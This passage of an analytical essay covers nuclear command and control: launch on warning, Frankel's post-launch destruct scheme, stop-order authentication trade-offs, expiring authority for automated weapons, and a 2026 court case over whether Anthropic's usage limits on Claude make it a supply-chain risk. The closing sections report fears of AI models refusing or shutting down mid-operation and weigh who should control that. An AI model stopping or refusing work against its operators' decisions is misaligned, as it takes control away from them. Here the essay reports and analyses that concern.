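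The second-strike argument is much weaker for a state whose forces might not survive. Suppose a state has 20 missiles in known positions and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, two missiles survive on average, but there is a 12 percent chance that none do. If the attacker's chance of destroying each missile rises to 99 percent, the chance that none survive rises to 82 percent. Leaders of such a state can reasonably say that waiting means giving up retaliation. If they all live in one capital, they may also not survive to order it.

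Launching on warning helps a state with a small arsenal only if the warning is reliable, and a state that can afford only 20 missiles probably can't afford many satellites and radars. The states with the strongest reason to launch early may therefore be the worst at recognising a false alarm. Mobile missiles and advance instructions to successors would let them wait, as Soviet planners intended with Perimeter, but mobile missiles take years to build. Until then, such a state has to risk either losing its missiles in an attack or launching them by mistake.

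### Calling back bombers and missiles

Strategic Air Command gave its bombers a procedure it called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". Crews on alert would fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a coded order to go on, so a radio failure would send them home. Under an ordinary recall, crews attack unless a message tells them to stop, and the same failure would lead them to bomb their targets.

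Missiles in service have no abort procedure after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) proposed giving armed missiles a control similar to the one safety officers could already use to blow up test missiles that went off course. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that, after an accidental launch, the responsible side would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials but found no official American study of how to do that after a missile had been launched.

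In his scheme, sensors near the silos or on satellites would report each launch to a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send a destruct code to the missile through a satellite, using a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. The centre would rarely have time to do this while the engines were still burning, so the missile would usually blow up in space.

Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper, but the other side's radars would still show a missile approaching, and its leaders might retaliate unless they saw the weapon destroyed. They might suspect that a conventional explosion was a trick that left the warhead intact, so Frankel considered setting off the warhead itself at very low yield, high above the earth, where orbiting detectors could confirm the explosion from its X-rays.

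The main objection to a self-destruct system was that an enemy might learn to use it. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* reports that General Power of Strategic Air Command feared agents could use the mechanism to "dud" the weapons. His command refused to put the devices on operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to destroy all the missiles in flight. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity, though they preferred his idea to electronic locks that would stop them from firing at all.

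Frankel had a good answer to the worry that an enemy might guess the destruct code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the missile accepts only 100 attempts, random guessing has about one chance in 43 million of succeeding. Theft is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed storing the codes in separate places and splitting each one so that no single centre held all of it. He also proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism, making a stolen destruct code useless. A president could send this second code after definitely deciding on war.

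The second code lets a president turn a revisable plan into a fixed one whenever he chooses. But Frankel made an exception for launch on warning, where the device is meant to allow the missiles to be destroyed if the warning proves false. The destruct code would therefore still work during a possible Soviet attack, which is when the Soviets would most want to have stolen it.

Frankel thought the device would also make launch on warning easier to believe. An enemy may doubt that any president would launch after a few minutes' thought, but a president who could still destroy the missiles in flight would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real. In this case, being able to revise the decision would strengthen the threat. But the other side would see hundreds of real missiles coming, with no reason to assume that anyone would destroy them, and might launch its own while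 the first president was still checking. Frankel acknowledged a related objection, that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles he meant to abort, and answered only that 40 years of nuclear history made this unrealistic.

His proposal is more convincing for a single missile that nobody meant to fire. Cole (2001) reported that former senator Sam Nunn revived the idea for such cases that year, arguing that self-destruct devices would protect countries from a renegade colonel more cheaply than missile defences. One missile gives an adversary less reason to retaliate at once, and its owner would lose little if a thief destroyed it.

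### Explaining an accident

Even a successful abort could start a war if the other side misread it. Under the 1971 agreement, the two governments were to report accidents over the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which they upgraded at the same time. Frankel wanted a similar link at the control centres, so officers could immediately pass on a stray missile's position and path.

A hotline call saying that a missile launch was an accident is hard to trust, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing to try to delay the reply. The call alone therefore gives the listener no reason to change his mind. It is more credible if the caller also provides something an attacker would not, such as the missile's exact path, so that the target can try to intercept it, or an explosion in space at the time he said to expect one.

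An accident is also a plausible explanation for one missile, but not for 200. Hotlines are therefore most useful for small accidents and for the early steps of an exchange between automated weapons, when a government can still prove its good faith by holding its fire.

### Lost orders and forged orders

A genuine stop order may not arrive, letting a mistaken attack go ahead, or forces may obey a false one and halt a response that the government wanted.

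A genuine order can fail to take effect even when every part of the system works. Leveson describes a hazard analysis of American missile defences, using a fictional version of the system because the real design is secret. A computer identifies a threat and sends the launcher a "Fire Enable" command. It then identifies the target as friendly and sends "Fire Disable" on a different channel. If the first command is delayed and arrives after the second, the launcher stays ready to fire. In another case, an operator switches the launcher from simulators to live interceptors, and until the computer registers the change, a command intended for a test can reach real weapons.

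Engineers could number the commands so that the launcher ignores an older one that arrives late. But a forger could then send a command with a very high number and make the launcher ignore every genuine order that followed. Many precautions against obeying an invalid order similarly increase the risk of ignoring a genuine one, and vice versa.

Suppose a stop order can travel over three separate links. Each link has a 70 percent chance of delivering a genuine order, or 40 percent if an enemy is jamming it, and an enemy has a 5 percent chance of forging an order on any one link. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the links as independent. The designers have to decide how many links must carry the order before the forces obey it.

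| Links required | Genuine order works | Genuine order works despite jamming | Forged order works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 97% | 78% | 14% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 78% | 35% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 34% | 6% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three links nearly eliminates forgery, but it also makes most genuine orders fail. The Norwegian and Swiss directives went further by telling officers to disbelieve any order to stop, which made both forged and genuine stop orders useless.

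A long random code eases this trade-off because it makes forgery less likely without making a genuine order less likely to arrive. An enemy could still steal the code, or capture somebody who knows it and force him to send it. Giving the code to more officials makes it more likely that a surviving official can stop the attack, but it also gives an enemy more people to bribe or threaten. Splitting the code into three pieces, any two of which are enough, is a reasonable compromise and corresponds to the middle row of the table.

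An enemy would gain far more from forging a stop order than from jamming one. A forged order could prevent retaliation altogether. A genuine order would also help the enemy, because it would stop missiles aimed at them. They are more likely to block it by accident, while attacking the command network to prevent a launch. However, a third party that wanted the two sides to fight would have a strong reason to jam a genuine order.

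A state might therefore want its enemy to spare some of its communications, and the enemy might be wise to do so. The American planners of 1973 reasoned this way about the Soviet national command. But no state can rely on its enemy to show such restraint.

### Stopping rules for automated systems

Designers of automated weapons can avoid depending on a stop order by making the weapon stop unless somebody tells it to continue. One way is to give it authority that expires. An air-defence battery might be free to fire by itself for only ten minutes after each signal from its commander. If the commander is dead or the link is down, the battery stops within ten minutes.

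The interval between signals has to suit the reliability of the link. If each signal has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, a battery that needs one every ten minutes to stay active has a 76 percent chance of shutting down at least once in a day. With hourly signals the chance falls to 21 percent, but a battery firing in error could continue for almost an hour. An enemy who can jam the signals can also shut the battery down. That may be tolerable for drones on a disputed border, where a shutdown might lose some equipment or ground. For a nuclear force, an expiry rule would encourage the decapitation attack that automatic retaliation is supposed to deter.

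The rule that forces should hold if they hear nothing raises the same difficulty. Bombers under positive control followed this rule, while the system Lowther proposed would treat silence as a reason to fire. The British letters of last resort combine the two rules, with a wait before the commander acts. A state with safe submarines can wait, but one that would lose its whole arsenal in the first hour has a reason to choose the more dangerous rule of firing on silence.

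Another choice is to put reversible steps first. A system that detects a threat could warn crews, move aircraft or turn on its defensive radars before it fires anything, which gives people time to find a mistake before it does serious harm. This worked in June 1980, when bomber crews only started their engines. But an adversary may take these early steps for preparations to attack, as Germany did in July 1914, and reversing them can leave forces unready for a while, as with the American alert bombers of 1961. They are safest when the other side can't see them or knows what they mean.

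Rules like these still need checking as the equipment changes. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for regular, independent reviews of how nuclear systems could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of weapons. It argued that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on AI assessments or has too little time to do otherwise. It also warned that some assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold, including that engineers can adequately test the technology.

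A review of this kind is useful because it happens in peacetime, when changing a plan is safe. It could find, for example, a launcher that accepts commands in the wrong order. But if a supplier updates an AI model several times between reviews, the reviewers will have examined a system no longer in use. They would have to review each important update, or the military would have to keep the approved version unchanged. Hruby and Miller also wanted governments to publish research on fail-safe protocols for AI where security allowed. Publication would help rivals too, which is an advantage here because each side is safer if the other can stop its own weapons.

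### Who should hold the channel

Frankel proposed that whoever may order a missile launch should also be the one who may abort it. If a president delegates launch authority to a commander, the power to abort should go to the same level. Officers below that level who have no say in the decision should operate either the launch equipment or the destruct equipment, but not both. These rules keep the power to abort with the people who answer for the decision to fire, and make it harder for one disloyal officer to misuse that power.

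The company that trains an AI model also has some influence over what it does. In 2026 that influence became the subject of a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his decision two to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

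The government argued that a military cannot depend on a tool that someone else might switch off. A Pentagon memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The appeals court's majority took seriously what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down during an operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that they did not matter under the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

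Anthropic answered that it had no such control. The company said in a court filing that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic can neither see how the military uses it nor shut it down, and that the Pentagon can test each model before deployment (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical review of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. It reasoned that the military would need new versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber".

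Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive or subversive acts and that a contractor does not commit one by openly enforcing limits on its product. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon had required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a fear of sudden sabotage, though a military at war may have had no quick replacement. In August a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

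The case is not settled. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed several earlier rulings by its panels that had favoured the executive.

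Both sides have a point about control, because they are talking about different stages of a plan. If Anthropic's description is right, it has no way to revise the plan during an operation. It influences the model earlier, in training, and a trained refusal works like a fixed rule that nobody in the field can change. The government is entitled to worry about such a rule in a system its forces depend on. But the same worry applies to any limit a manufacturer builds into a weapon, and the usual remedy is to test the weapon and buy a different one if it won't do the job.

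The officer who can order an attack is better placed than a model's supplier to hold the power to stop the model while it is in use, as long as he knows in advance what it will refuse to do. An enemy could hack or threaten a company as well as an army, and company executives would seldom know enough about an operation to judge whether stopping it would save lives or lead to more deaths. Suppliers may still understand better than officers how their models fail, and Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That is a good reason for the military to hear a supplier's warnings before it deploys a model and to keep an engineer within reach afterwards.
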